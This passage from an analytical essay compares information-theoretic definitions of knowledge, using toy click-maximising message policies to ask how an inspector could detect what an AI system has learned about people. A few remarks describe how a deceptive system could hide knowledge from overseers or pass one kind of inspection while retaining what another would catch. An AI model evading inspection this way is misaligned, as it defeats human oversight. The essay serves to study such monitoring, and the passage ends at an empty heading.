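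I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

so that the full detailed history predicts the coarse future no better than the coarse history does. For a system whose next detailed state depends only on its present one, it is enough that all the detailed states within a group have the same probability of moving into each group.

This condition admits more than Flint wanted. As Rosas and colleagues point out, pure noise satisfies it, since neither history predicts anything and both sides are zero. Anything that never changes also satisfies it, because it predicts itself perfectly. If a photon leaves a permanent chemical mark on the computer's case, then "marked" and "unmarked" form a valid layer, and the imprint counts as knowledge again. Flint's definition excludes only the marks that later disturbances scramble. Excluding everything static would also exclude W, which is static once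 training has finished.

Learning also conflicts with self-prediction. In a closed system, the detailed state includes the person who is about to click or not click. The search's next tally depends on that click, which the present tally doesn't determine. The same holds for anything that learns. If a region's coarse state predicted its next coarse state as well as the whole system could, the region could never gain information about a fixed fact outside it. The obvious amendment is to require that the coarse state and the incoming signal together predict the next coarse state, which is how engineers already think about computers. But this requires a boundary between the machine and its inputs, which Flint had hoped not to assume.

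### Why the coarse state knows only its own entropy

A reader of the post found a flaw in the definition itself. Every detailed state belongs to exactly one group, so the detailed state of the whole system determines the coarse state of the region. If X is the detailed state of the whole system, no uncertainty about Z remains once X is known, and

I(Z;X) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = H(Z) − 0 = H(Z).

The mutual information in Flint's definition therefore equals the entropy of the coarse state. The reader noted that the same objection had been raised against information about oneself. Flint replied that he had overlooked this, and that he had been wrong to think digital abstraction layers neatly solved the problem of self-knowledge.

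So W and a wording chosen by coin toss again score one bit each. Scoring W at 0.71 bits and the coin toss at zero requires comparing the coarse state with something outside the region, such as T. This repair is enough for a policy's knowledge of people, but the same formula then can't cover self-knowledge, which Flint hoped it would.

### The data recorder

Even with the repair, Flint rejects the definition because of a computer that simply saves every image from its camera. Its files are ordinary digital states, and they hold at least as much information about the surroundings as a model built from the same images. Flint is willing to say that the computer accumulates some knowledge, but he finds it strange that replacing the data with a model derived from them should always count as a net decrease. Turning observations into a model somebody could act on should normally count as a gain,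 but it adds no new observations, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot raise the mutual information. One commenter added that making a valuable abstraction requires throwing some information away, so one should expect a loss.

The recorder's log (C) and the exploiter's bit (A) show how large the loss can be. The log holds 0.81 bits about T, but it also holds the results of forty particular trials, which depended mostly on chance. Given T, each trial of the effective wording has an entropy of 0.88 bits and each trial of the other wording 0.47 bits, so twenty of each come to about 27 bits. Morris and colleagues make the same distinction for networks, separating information about a particular dataset, which they call unintended memorization, from information about the process that generated the data, which they call generalization. In the wording example, T corresponds to that process.

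| What is stored | Bits about T | Bits about chance events in the trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log (C) | 0.81 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| The chosen wording W (A) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

(The figures for the log leave out the order of the messages. The 0.29 bits in W reflect the luck that sometimes makes the wrong wording win.)

Suppose a computer holds the log, works out W and stores both. Its information about the world doesn't change. If it then deletes the log, it loses nearly 27 bits, almost all of them about who happened to click. Counting only information about T removes most of the absurdity, since the loss shrinks to 0.10 bits, but producing W still never counts as a gain. Encrypting the log and destroying the private key, which produces the locked log (D), doesn't change the measure. An inspector who relied on it would see no change when the log became useless and a small decline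 when somebody replaced it with a working policy.

Something like this happens in real networks. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large datasets of ordinary text instead of random strings, the networks memorised more until their capacity was full. With still larger datasets, they memorised less, because they had begun to learn reusable general patterns. Someone who tracked only the memorised information would see it decline just as the networks became more generally capable.

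Whether the inspector finds an increase in information depends on the region chosen. If the region is only the memory that will hold the model, and the log sits on another disk, then computing W raises the region's information about T from zero to 0.71 bits. Flint's claim that the process never increases mutual information is true only when the region already includes the observations. The search counts as accumulating knowledge only because the region can exclude them. Even then, the model scores lower than a plain copy of the log, which would raise the same memory's information by 0.81 bits. To rank the model higher, a definition would have to give credit for computation already done.

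### Training and deployment

The stored wording of A, the exploiter, gains 0.71 bits over forty training trials and nothing after that. A does nearly all of its exploiting after release, when it keeps sending messages indefinitely but the information in its file no longer changes. Flint's requirement that anything with goal-directed influence must accumulate knowledge therefore holds for A only if the period examined includes training, and A is a counterexample if the period covers deployment alone.

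The reactive exploiter (B) has no training phase, so any knowledge it gains comes from live users. Its first choice of wording carries no information about T, its second carries 0.029 bits, its third 0.005 and its fourth 0.017, after which the figure settles near 0.011. By this definition, B accumulates a little knowledge, loses most of it, regains some, and then stops accumulating, even though it responds to clicks in the same way throughout.

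A level total can hide real learning if the world is changing. Suppose that people's preference has a 1% chance of reversing before each message. After a hundred messages, A's stored wording is right only 56% of the time and carries about 0.01 bits, and that amount will keep falling towards zero. B is also right about 56% of the time, but it will stay at that level because fresh clicks keep replacing outdated information.

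Physicists who study sensors measure this with the learning rate, which is the rate at which a sensor's own changes increase its mutual information with the signal. *Energy and information flows in autonomous systems* (2022) explains that in a steady state this gain exactly offsets the information that becomes irrelevant as the signal changes, so the total stays constant. Brittain, Jones and Ouldridge (2017), in *What we learn from the learning rate*, found that in more complex steady-state systems the learning rate behaves quite differently from the mutual information and reflects how fast the sensor has to update. In the changing world, then, B's learning rate is positive and A's is zero, although their totals briefly match.

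This would help an inspector find systems that keep adapting to people. It would not rank them by how well they adapt, since Brittain and colleagues also give an example in which tuning a sensor for the highest learning rate apparently makes it worse. If people's tastes stay fixed, B's learning rate also falls to zero, because there is no outdated information to replace and its gains and losses cancel.

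### Where the boundary belongs

So far the region has been the policy's own memory, which for a network means its weights. An inspector who wants to know what a policy has learned about people has to leave them out of the region, even though exploitation involves the policy and its users together. T is a fact about the users, so a region that contains them holds the full bit from the start and can't gain any more, whatever the policy does.

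Including the service's records makes more sense. Suppose the service logs A's messages and the clicks they get. After two hundred messages, the effective wording will have received about 60 clicks and the ineffective one about 20, so the log identifies T almost with certainty. The information about T in the policy and log together rises from 0.71 bits to nearly one, while the policy file doesn't change. If the developers later retrain the policy on the log, the next version can use the added information. They could therefore measure this region to anticipate what a later version might know. The measurement wouldn't show whether the present policy exploits anyone, because a log of randomly chosen wordings would also identify T.

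The widest plausible boundary includes the whole training process, with its candidates and logs. Hledík and colleagues prove that, in evolution, the state of a population contains at least as much information as a genome drawn from it, which contains at least as much as the organism's traits. Selection can shape the variety within a population without leaving a sign in the average genome, and a genome may affect more than the measured traits. The ordering suggests how the regions compare in training. For A, the corresponding figures are 0.81 bits in the training logs, 0.71 in the policy and 0.71 in the messages it sends.

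Flint lists natural selection, culture and cognition as processes that accumulate knowledge, and natural selection does so outside any one organism. The information a moth's genes carry about flowers does not grow during its lifetime, although those genes help it feed. A is in the same position as the moth. If "accumulating knowledge" describes a process, then the search that selected A did the accumulating, but the definition still allows A to have the knowledge that the search accumulated.

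Reserving the word "knowledge" for the process would not protect the users, because A will keep getting its nine extra points even if the developers end the search and delete its logs. The policy depends less on the process that produced it than a genome does. Hledík and colleagues distinguish the accumulation of genetic information from its maintenance, because mutation would gradually erase the information if selection stopped. A stored file needs no such maintenance, and W goes out of date only if people change.

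This is a serious problem for Flint's idea of detecting accumulation after release. Someone who began measuring on the day of deployment would see a flat line for A, a line for B that flattened after the first few messages, and a steadily climbing line for a harmless recorder that logged every click and never used the log. To catch A, the developers would have to start measuring before training and rerun the training on populations with different tastes. If they received the policy already trained, they would have to find out how much information it held on the first day, which the growth curve doesn't show.

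## Knowledge as information the system acts on

An inspector who receives a finished policy did not see it learn, but can still intervene and measure how much performance it loses. The transplant test moves a system, including its memory, into a changed environment. The scrambling test destroys the correlation between the system's memory and its environment and leaves everything else unchanged. If performance drops, the system was acting on information about its surroundings, and under this proposal that information is its knowledge.

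### Moving a system to a changed environment

The transplant test comes from *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, in which Flint tries defining knowledge as whatever brings about, or "precipitates", effective goal-directed action. He had used this idea informally to judge his earlier definitions and wanted to see whether he could formalize it.

Flint begins with a computer that searches the sky for a satellite to send it a message. The computer has only enough power to transmit once. At first it has no information about the satellite's position, and its chance of eventually finding the satellite is about the same wherever the satellite is. It then combines noisy radio signals into an estimate. Just before it transmits, it will succeed if the satellite is where the estimate puts it and do badly if the satellite is anywhere else. Gaining knowledge has made the computer less robust,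 though one might expect the opposite. Flint suggests that accumulating knowledge may mean gradually committing to some ways the world could be at the expense of others.

Similarly, before its trials, the search in the wording example would do equally well whether or not people prefer urgency. Once it selects the urgent wording, its policy will do well only where they do.

Commitment alone can't be knowledge, because a policy that picked the urgent wording by coin toss would be just as committed. Flint adds the missing comparison with an example of two go-karts. One uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans its steering. Suppose somebody freezes the world as this kart enters a right turn and replaces the turn with a left one. The kart needs several observations to register the change and has already begun to steer right, so it takes the left turn worse than if it had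 approached a left turn all along. The other kart steers by bumping into walls. The swap makes no difference to it, because it would have driven straight into the wall of a left turn anyway. This is still true if the kart also records all its sensor data, although the recording holds more information about the course than the planning kart does.

Flint's general procedure, which he calls a "kidnap", has four steps:

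1. Put the system in an environment and let it run up to a chosen moment.
2. Move it, with its internal state intact, to a similar but different environment, and measure how well it performs there.
3. Measure how well the same system performs in the second environment when it has been there from the start.
4. Repeat this for many environments. The system's knowledge is the extent to which it systematically performs worse after a move.

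For the trained exploiter (A), let the search finish in one kind of world, switch learning off, and move the policy to a world of the other kind. W was right with probability 0.95 at home, so it is right with probability 0.05 after the move, and the click rate is

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.015 + 0.095 = 0.11.

A policy trained by the search in the second world would get 29%, so the gap is 18 points. A wording chosen by coin toss gets 20% in either world, so it has no gap. By this test, A has knowledge, although it has never made a prediction, and the coin toss has none. The gap grows as the search learns. It would be 4 points if the search stopped after one trial of each wording and 11 after five.

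If learning stayed on, the gap would eventually close, so its measured size would depend on how long the inspector kept measuring. A search that kept adding clicks to its old tallies would need roughly twenty more trials of each wording just to cancel the lead it had built up in its original setting.

The result depends even more on what counts as "the start". The 18-point gap comes from comparing A with a policy trained in the second world. If the start is the day of release, the comparison is between two copies of the same file, which both get 11%, so the gap is zero. Flint's example doesn't raise this problem because his karts learn the course as they drive. For a policy that learned during training, the inspector has to rerun the training on a different population, as they would to measure growth.

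On the first message after a move, the reactive exploiter (B) uses the effective wording with probability 0.4375 instead of 0.5625, which lowers its click rate by 2.5 percentage points. On the next message, its click rate is 1.5 points higher than that of a policy that had been there all along, because B is more likely to have just failed and switched. The difference continues to alternate in sign and shrink. B's total loss is less than 0.02 clicks, whereas A loses nearly 0.2 clicks on every message it sends.

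So B has practically no knowledge by this test, which is the result Flint wanted for the wall-bumping kart. But B exploits people too. At the more extreme click rates of 90% and 10%, B reaches 82%. After a transplant, it would drop to 18% for one message and then return to normal. A policy that relearns its users' tastes this quickly is arguably more worrying than one that never updates, yet its average gap over a day of messages would be close to zero. An inspector could detect any knowledge in B's rule only by moving B to a world where people tire of whatever just worked, and comparing its rule with one that a search had selected there.

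### The map that nobody used

Flint rejects the definition using the example of a sailing ship that charts a coastline and then sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depends on the map, so a transplant could not damage performance. Yet anyone aboard would have seen the crew making an accurate map, and it seems strange to deny that this was knowledge. We can't defend the definition by saying that the ship had knowledge and lost it, because the definition implies that the ship never had any.

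The forecaster (E) is in the same position as the ship. It holds the same bit as A but sends no messages, so it has no click rate for a transplant to lower. An inspector could instead score the accuracy of its announcements, which would fall from 95% to 5% after a transplant. But if a forecaster were built to announce the opposite of W, the transplant would raise its accuracy from 5% to 95%. Its measured knowledge would then be negative, although it holds the same information as E.

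This is a serious shortcoming for Flint's purposes. The robot vacuum's unused model of human psychology is a map of this kind, and so is anything a deceptive system knows but doesn't act on while its overseers are watching. A policy that held W but sent random wordings during the test would look exactly like the recorder (C), whose gap is zero because it sends random wordings everywhere.

Research on AI deception offers a more cautious reading of a zero gap. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition under which an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which credits this definition to Ward and colleagues, adds that one cannot identify an agent's belief from its behaviour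 if that behaviour does not respond to the truth of the proposition. On this reading, the zero gap leaves open whether the recorder knows anything. The definition fits A less well. The finished policy never observes what people prefer, so how it would have acted on a different observation is defined only if the agent includes the search.

Charlie Steiner, commenting under *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, thought the sunken map clearly seems like knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to somebody in the surroundings, even before we see anyone use them. Steiner added that predicting legibility from the positions of a map's atoms would give odd exceptions without also modelling who might read it. Treating legibility as the test gives sensible results for the unused records. Many people could read the recorder's log, and somebody who knew the coding could read the forecaster's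 bit, but nobody could read the locked log (D). However, the definition then no longer refers only to the region and its physics. It also helps least with the vacuum, whose model of psychology might be legible only to the vacuum itself.

Another commenter proposed building the reader into the definition. Knowledge of a coastline accumulates in a map, accessibly to a navigator, to the extent that the navigator can adapt to the coastline by looking at the map and not at the coast. The commenter gave four conditions for saying that a navigator is using the map:

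- Changing the map changes how the navigator steers.
- Without the map, the ship would reach its destination in a smaller range of circumstances.
- Seeing the coast as well as the map would widen that range only a little.
- Seeing the coast would widen it a lot if the navigator had no map.

An unused map still contains accessible knowledge if some small change, such as carrying it on board, would lead the navigator to use it.

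This works fairly well for the wording example. Connecting the forecaster to something that sends messages is a small change, and the combination would get A's 29%. The recorder would need a slightly larger change, a short routine to count clicks. No small change would make the locked log usable. The commenter also saw a difficulty, which is that no small change would make a helmsman on the other side of the world use the map, because it doesn't serve his goal.

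In another objection under the post, a commenter argued that Flint can't accept the map as knowledge while dismissing the recording kart, because somebody could also board that kart and find accurate sensor data. The commenter thought the two differ only in how much computation a reader must do before the record helps with steering.

John Wentworth's comment describes a model of economic agents in which use doesn't matter. For example, a medieval smith chooses in advance how to treat iron of every possible composition. His plan has constraints, such as how many ploughs he can make from a given amount of iron. Ignorance is another constraint, because he must treat two compositions the same way if he can't distinguish them. A piece of paper whose symbols vary with the composition relaxes that constraint, because he can treat the iron differently depending on which symbol he sees.

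In the wording example, a sender with no information must follow the same plan in both kinds of world and can average at most 20%. With W, the best plan gets 29%. A sender that must choose one wording and keep to it also gets at most 29% with the recorder's log, because the best choice is whichever wording got more clicks, which is W. The log's extra 0.10 bits don't affect that choice. In Wentworth's model, unused information counts because it improves the best available plan. The locked log also counts, unless computing time is among the constraints. Calling one plan better than another requires first specifying what the sender is trying to get.

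### Scrambling the correlation

A transplant to the opposite kind of world reverses the relation between W and people's preference. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose an intervention that removes the relation instead. They use "syntactic information" for any correlation between a system and its environment, and "semantic information" for the part that is causally necessary for the system to maintain its own existence. Their viability function, V, measures the system's "degree of existence" at a given time.

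Write X₀ and Y₀ for the initial states of the system and its environment, with joint distribution p(x₀,y₀). Scrambling replaces this with p(x₀)p(y₀). Every state remains as common as before, but the system's state no longer depends on the environment's. Let the actual and the scrambled versions both run until a later time τ. The value of the stored information is then

ΔV = V(actual distribution of X at τ) − V(scrambled distribution of X at τ).

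The scrambling is like swapping systems between environments. Rocks swapped between fields don't crumble any sooner over the next year, and hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean are in much the same condition an hour later, so their information about their surroundings has very little value. But birds that remember where they hid food are more likely to die within the year if someone moves them to random parts of the forest, so their information has a high value.

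Scrambling W means randomly swapping finished policies between the two kinds of world. Each policy then uses the effective wording half the time, and the click rate falls from 29% to 20%. If we use click rate as the measure of viability, the information in W is worth nine percentage points. This is half the transplant gap because half of the swapped policies end up in the kind of world they came from.

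You can't tell from the value of information how many bits produced it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore consider partial scramblings, in which the system loses some distinctions about its environment and keeps others. The amount of semantic information is the smallest mutual information that leaves viability unchanged. In their example, a simulated agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations. It has exact information about which one contains food, so it holds log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. It can eat food in its own location or either neighbouring one straight away, so confusing those three doesn't reduce its viability. It needs to distinguish only whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or somewhere in between. These have probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives 1.37 bits. All of A's 0.71 bits about T are semantic if the measure is clicks, while none of the recorder's 0.81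 bits are.

Information can also hurt the system that holds it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. Similarly, a policy that stored W but always sent the other wording would have a click rate of 11%. Scrambling would raise the rate to 20%, so the value of the policy's information is minus nine points. The amount of semantic information is still 0.71 bits, because it depends on whether the correlation affects the click rate, not on the direction of the effect. This definition handles such systems better than the transplant test does.

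LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, construct controllers with identical information profiles but opposite results on a simple task. They conclude that causal information is necessary for this kind of regulation but isn't a measure of agency. Their method of flipping one bit and watching the response would also help find W. Flipping W changes every later message, which by their measure is a full bit of causal influence. But flipping a wording chosen by coin toss has the same effect. The flip shows that the bit controls the messages, but showing that the bit is about people requires comparing click rates across both kinds of world.

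The reactive exploiter fares better under scrambling than under transplantation because Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat information a system acquires while running separately from information it has stored at the start. They measure acquired information by transfer entropy, which is how much the environment's present state helps predict the system's next state, given the system's present state. B acquires about 0.04 bits about T with each message. Feeding B false click reports that don't depend on the wording would scramble this flow. B would then send the effective wording half the time and lose its 1.25-point advantage. A would lose nothing because it acquires no information after release.

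| System | Transplant gap | Loss from scrambling stored information | Loss from scrambling incoming clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained exploiter | 18 points | 9 points | None |
| B, reactive exploiter | Fades within a few messages | Fades within a few messages | 1.25 points |
| C, recorder | None | None | None |
| D, locked log | Sends no messages | Sends no messages | Sends no messages |
| E, forecaster | Sends no messages | Sends no messages | Sends no messages |

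Scrambling therefore shows that both exploiters act on information about people, and when each obtained it. This fits better than the transplant test with Flint's requirement that goal-directed influence implies knowledge, but scrambling does not identify any knowledge in the forecaster.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, added noise to a simulated forager's sense of direction. The forager moves across a plain, turns towards food it detects within a certain distance, and starves if it finds too little. The researchers used its expected lifetime as the measure of its viability and simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels. Lifetimes hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, and then dropped sharply. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the distances at which the forager can collect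 and detect food. If it can detect food ten times as far away as it can collect it, it needs about 5 bits of directional information per sighting, and any further precision barely extends its life. The same pattern appeared when the forager searched in other ways, such as wandering at random.

Sowinski and colleagues could degrade a sensor whose purpose they knew. An inspector with a single copy of A could do something similar by replacing W with a coin toss. The click rate would fall from 30% to 20% where W was right and rise from 10% to 20% where it was wrong. Averaged over the ensemble, the loss is again nine points. But nobody knows in advance which numbers in a trained network correspond to W. Randomising a large share of them might leave the network unable to write a sentence, and clicks would then fall for a reason unrelated to knowledge of people. A cleaner scramble would replace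 the network with a counterpart trained on people with different tastes, but this would again require retraining.

### Filtering information by what matters

Another approach is to count only information about things that matter to the system, whether or not the system acts on it. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, defines useful internal structure as

C = I(M; Z | H),

where M is the system's internal state, Z stands for the future facts about the environment that matter for its survival or goal, and H is its raw history of observations and actions. The quantity is the information that M provides about Z beyond what H already provides.

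In Djordjevic's example, one hidden bit determines the correct action, and the observations also contain an irrelevant bit. One agent, the rule learner, stores only the relevant bit. Another, the memoriser, stores the correct action for all four combinations of the two bits, and a third agent stores only the irrelevant bit. The rule learner and the memoriser both have one bit of useful structure and make no mistakes in training, but the memoriser needs two bits of storage. The third agent has no useful structure and is right half the time. Djordjevic then tried the agents on 1,000 tasks with one to four irrelevant bits. The rule learner succeeded on all of them, the memoriser on 54% and the third agent on none.

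If the goal is clicks, Z is T, and A and the forecaster both have 0.71 bits of useful structure. Unlike the tests by intervention, this measure includes the forecaster. But the recorder and the locked log get 0.81 bits, because the formula doesn't require the system to use M or even be able to read it. Djordjevic assesses use separately, through success across tasks. The scores also assume that H covers only the current episode and excludes the training trials. If H included those trials, all four systems would score zero, because neither W nor the log adds anything to the trials. Djordjevic presents the formula as a candidate and leaves open how to estimate it in real systems.

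Demski's proposal ties information to a goal and also accounts for whether the information is accessible. He first defines knowledge as mutual information, then adds tacit knowledge, or know-how, which is an object's ability to take part successfully in some pattern. In this thin sense, a screw knows how to fit a threaded hole. An object learns, relative to a goal, if experience lets it meet that goal in more situations. Information about an event is accessible to the goal if it contributes to that improvement. An event near a sleeping person may leave slight changes in their cells, but if nothing they do ever depends on those changes, the information in them is not accessible to any goal that matters to them.

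On this account, W is accessible to the goal of getting clicks, while the locked log isn't accessible to any goal. The recorder's log isn't accessible either until the system has what Demski calls a "translation system" to unpack it. Flint liked the approach and had also come to think that knowledge has a lot to do with being useful for a goal, but he objected that somebody now has to say what a goal is.

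### Clicks, revenue and survival

Choosing a different goal can reverse the conclusion about A. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as the negative entropy of the system's own distribution of states, partly because a living thing must stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take. A's file stays the same whether or not anybody clicks. Across the ensemble, W stands for "urgent" in half the worlds and "flattering" in the other half, and scrambling doesn't change those proportions. The value of A's information is therefore exactly zero, so by this measure A has no semantic information.

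Measuring revenue gives different results. If every click earns £1, W raises the average income per message from 20p to 29p. But suppose people who click the less effective wording tend to be serious customers and spend £3 each, while clicks on the effective wording still earn £1. Both wordings then earn 30p per message (0.30 × £1 and 0.10 × £3), so scrambling W doesn't change revenue. If those customers spend £4, scrambling W increases revenue. In all three cases, A gets its extra clicks from the same people in the same way.

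Continued deployment is the closest thing a policy has to survival. Suppose the owner withdraws any policy with a click rate below 15%. A survives in 95% of worlds and scrambled copies survive in 50%, so the value of W is 45 percentage points. With a 5% cutoff, every copy survives and the value of W is zero. If a regulator withdraws policies with click rates above 25% for manipulating people, A survives in 5% of worlds and the value of W is minus 45 points. The amount of semantic information is 0.71 bits under both the 15% cutoff and the regulator's rule, but zero under the 5% cutoff.

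Researchers disagree about whether viability also depends on somebody's choice. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function from outside. They still prefer it to an ordinary measure of utility, because it applies to any physical system and because almost any goal requires an agent to keep existing. They hope that researchers might eventually derive it from the dynamics of the system and its environment. Sowinski and colleagues and a later review, *The Physics of Life* (2025), already describe viability as internal to the system. That is reasonable for a forager that starves without food. It is much harder to defend in *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), where the measure of viability is channel capacity, the most information that a communication channel can carry. A designer has good reason to care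 about capacity, but a drug delivery system doesn't cease to exist when its capacity falls. Djordjevic says that the goal is a parameter of the framework and doesn't follow from physics alone.

For a trained policy, one could take the goal from its training. This resembles teleosemantics, a theory in the philosophy of biology under which a trait carries information about something if selection favoured the trait because the two were correlated. A frog snaps at small black spots because such spots were usually flies in its evolutionary past. Likewise, the search kept W because W got clicks. Kolchinsky and Wolpert set this theory aside because it applies only to products of natural selection and depends on a system's history, whereas they want a definition based on what the system does now. These objections matter little for A, because a selection process produced it and its developers know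 what they rewarded. Taking the goal from training seems the least arbitrary choice for an exploitative policy, and it gives W a value of nine points. But it would miss knowledge that a system acquired as a by-product. For example, nobody rewarded the robot vacuum for understanding psychology, so if its model never helped it clean, selection didn't favour the model.

To avoid choosing, an inspector could count information as knowledge if it would help with any goal at all. The forecaster's bit, the sunken map and the vacuum's model would then all qualify. So would the imprint on the computer's case, which would help anyone who wanted to state where the object was, and the locked log, which would help anyone who wanted more clicks. The inspector could then exclude the imprint and the log only on the grounds that nobody could feasibly extract their information for any purpose.

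## Knowledge as information that can be used to predict

A definition of knowledge as information that somebody could feasibly extract must specify who is extracting it and with what resources. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information for somebody who must predict one variable from another using only predictors from a stated family. It is the amount by which the second variable improves the best prediction that family allows. On this proposal, a system knows about T to the extent that its state helps a limited predictor predict T.

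### Prediction by a limited family

Let X be what the predictor may look at, such as the contents of a memory, and let Y be what it has to predict. The predictive family V is a set of functions f. Each function takes either a value x or no input, written ∅, and returns a probability distribution over the values of Y. The probability it gives to y after seeing x is f[x](y). Xu and colleagues define

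H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)],

H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](Y)],

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The penalty −log f[x](y) is zero if the predictor gave probability 1 to what happened, and it grows as that probability shrinks. E is the average over the ensemble, and "inf" is the lowest average penalty that predictors in the family can reach or approach. V-information, the quantity in the last line, is how much seeing X reduces this lowest average penalty.

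The family must also allow a predictor to ignore X, so that any forecast it could make after seeing X is also available without seeing X. This ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

For the trained exploiter (A), a predictor that can't see W does best by giving each wording a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of one bit. A predictor that reads W and gives it a probability of 0.95 has an average penalty of

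0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits,

so W provides 0.71 bits of usable information to anyone who can read a single bit.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a pointwise version that scores single cases, and this score can be negative when the predictor would have done better by ignoring its input. W scores 0.93 bits in a world where it is right and −3.32 bits in a world where it is wrong, and its average over the ensemble is again 0.71 bits. An inspector still can't know that 0.95 is the right probability to use without the ensemble.

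### What different predictors get from the five systems

The table shows how many bits about T each system provides to three families of predictors. Each entry is one stored wording and, if the system records results, its result.

| System | Can read one entry | Can read everything and count | Unlimited computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained exploiter | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B, reactive exploiter | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
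| C, recorder | 0.047 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| D, locked log | About 0 | About 0 | 0.81 |
| E, forecaster | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

One entry in the recorder's log gives only as much information as one trial. To get all 0.81 bits, the predictor must count the clicks for each wording and convert the lead into a probability.

How much information a predictor can use also depends on the format of the log. A linear predictor multiplies each stored number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. If the log has one column for clicks on urgent messages and another for clicks on flattering ones, a linear predictor can get the full 0.81 bits. If the messages instead went out in random order, and one column records the wording while the other records whether the person clicked, the best linear predictor gets exactly zero bits. Each column has the same average whether people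 prefer urgency or flattery. Only the combination of wording and click differs, and a weighted sum of the separate columns can't capture that.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what several fields mean by "representation", gives a biological example. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear predictor could use it only after further processing.

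An inspector who tries only one family may therefore miss knowledge stored in another format. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in networks trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from an adversary. On three datasets, the training worked well against the kind of adversary it used, but other kinds could still recover the attribute. Similarly, a policy trained to pass one kind of inspection could still contain knowledge about people that another kind would detect.

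The locked log (D) gives any feasible predictor almost no information, as a useful definition should imply. This result depends on the encryption adding random padding, as real schemes do, and on the key differing from world to world. Without padding, somebody might find the log by guessing, because it is short. If every world used the same pair of keys, some fast program would have the private key written into it. Nobody could find this program, but it would still belong to the family of fast programs, so V-information would be 0.81 bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object more generally that V-information limits the time needed to run a predictor but not the time needed to find it.

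### Computation can add usable information

Working out W from the log can increase V-information but never mutual information. For predictors that can read only one entry, replacing the log with W raises the usable information from 0.047 to 0.71 bits. The increase comes from counting that the search did and these predictors can't do, not from new observations.

Xu and colleagues use encryption to make the same point. Let X be an encrypted message, t the operation that decrypts it, and V a family of ordinary language-processing functions. Then

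I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0.

The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for V-information. In the wording example, encrypting the log and destroying the private key reduces V-information by 0.81 bits but leaves mutual information unchanged.

This answers Flint's complaint about the data recorder, but only for some predictors. For a predictor that can count, computing W adds nothing, and deleting the log afterwards still loses 0.10 bits. That seems reasonable, since a statistician with the log doesn't need anyone else to work out W. This dependence on the predictor also explains why a robot vacuum's model of psychology is more worrying than its video. The vacuum may be able to use the model directly but might never manage to derive it from the video.

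Limiting the predictor also helps with the rock in orbit, whose surface has an imprint of human affairs that nobody could feasibly read. Xu and colleagues tested a similar problem with videos of digits that moved according to deterministic rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. When they limited the predictor to a particular type of image network, usable information generally fell as the frames got further apart, and they could use it to recover the order of frames less than nine apart.

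Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in estimating V-information from samples. The limit is smaller for simpler families and larger samples, but it can be very loose. For W, each sample is a policy from a fresh run of the search. Even with 1,000 such policies, one term of the limit alone allows an error of 0.67 bits at 90% confidence. In practice, though, a hundred policies would be enough to show that W is right about 95% of the time, give or take two percentage points.

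### Whose prediction is it?

Someone who receives one of A's messages can predict T as well as someone who reads A's memory, because the message reveals W. Both get 0.71 bits. But A itself never makes this prediction, because its circuitry turns W into a message and not into a probability. An outsider supplies the predictor, and may be supplying some of the knowledge with it.

The outsider has to know whether W matches people's preference or is its opposite, because a search that kept the wording with fewer clicks would leave the same kind of bit with the reverse meaning. The outsider also has to know how reliable W is. Suppose the only available predictors either treat W as certain or ignore it and guess fifty-fifty. Treating W as certain incurs an infinite penalty in the 5% of worlds where W is wrong, so the best predictor ignores W and the usable information is zero.

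However, the forecaster (E) also only states which wording works, without giving a probability. Anyone using its announcement needs to know how reliable E is and whether E was built to announce the opposite of W. The outsider's contribution therefore doesn't distinguish A from E. The same predictor also has to work in every world, so it can't have T built into it. Everything in its forecast that varies with people's preference comes from W. This is a good reason to credit A with the information, even though somebody else makes the prediction.

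That argument no longer works when an inspector has one policy in one world, as is usual in practice. T is then constant, and a predictor can get it right without seeing W. The inspector has to ask about something that varies within the world, such as what each recipient prefers. Suppose a more elaborate version of A reads people's profiles and chooses a wording for each of them. The inspector takes a thousand recipients whose preferences are known and trains a predictor to infer them from the policy's internal state. If younger people tend to prefer urgent wording and the internal state contains each person's age, the predictor can learn the connection between age and preference from the thousand examples, even if the policy supplied only the ages.

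Baker and colleagues distinguish four conditions that people may require a representation to meet: it carries information, the information is relevant to a goal, the information is in a usable format, and the system uses it. W meets all four if the goal is clicks. The copied age could meet the first three without affecting any message. A successful outside predictor shows that somebody could use the information, but showing that the policy uses it requires an intervention such as scrambling.

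### Probes and control tasks

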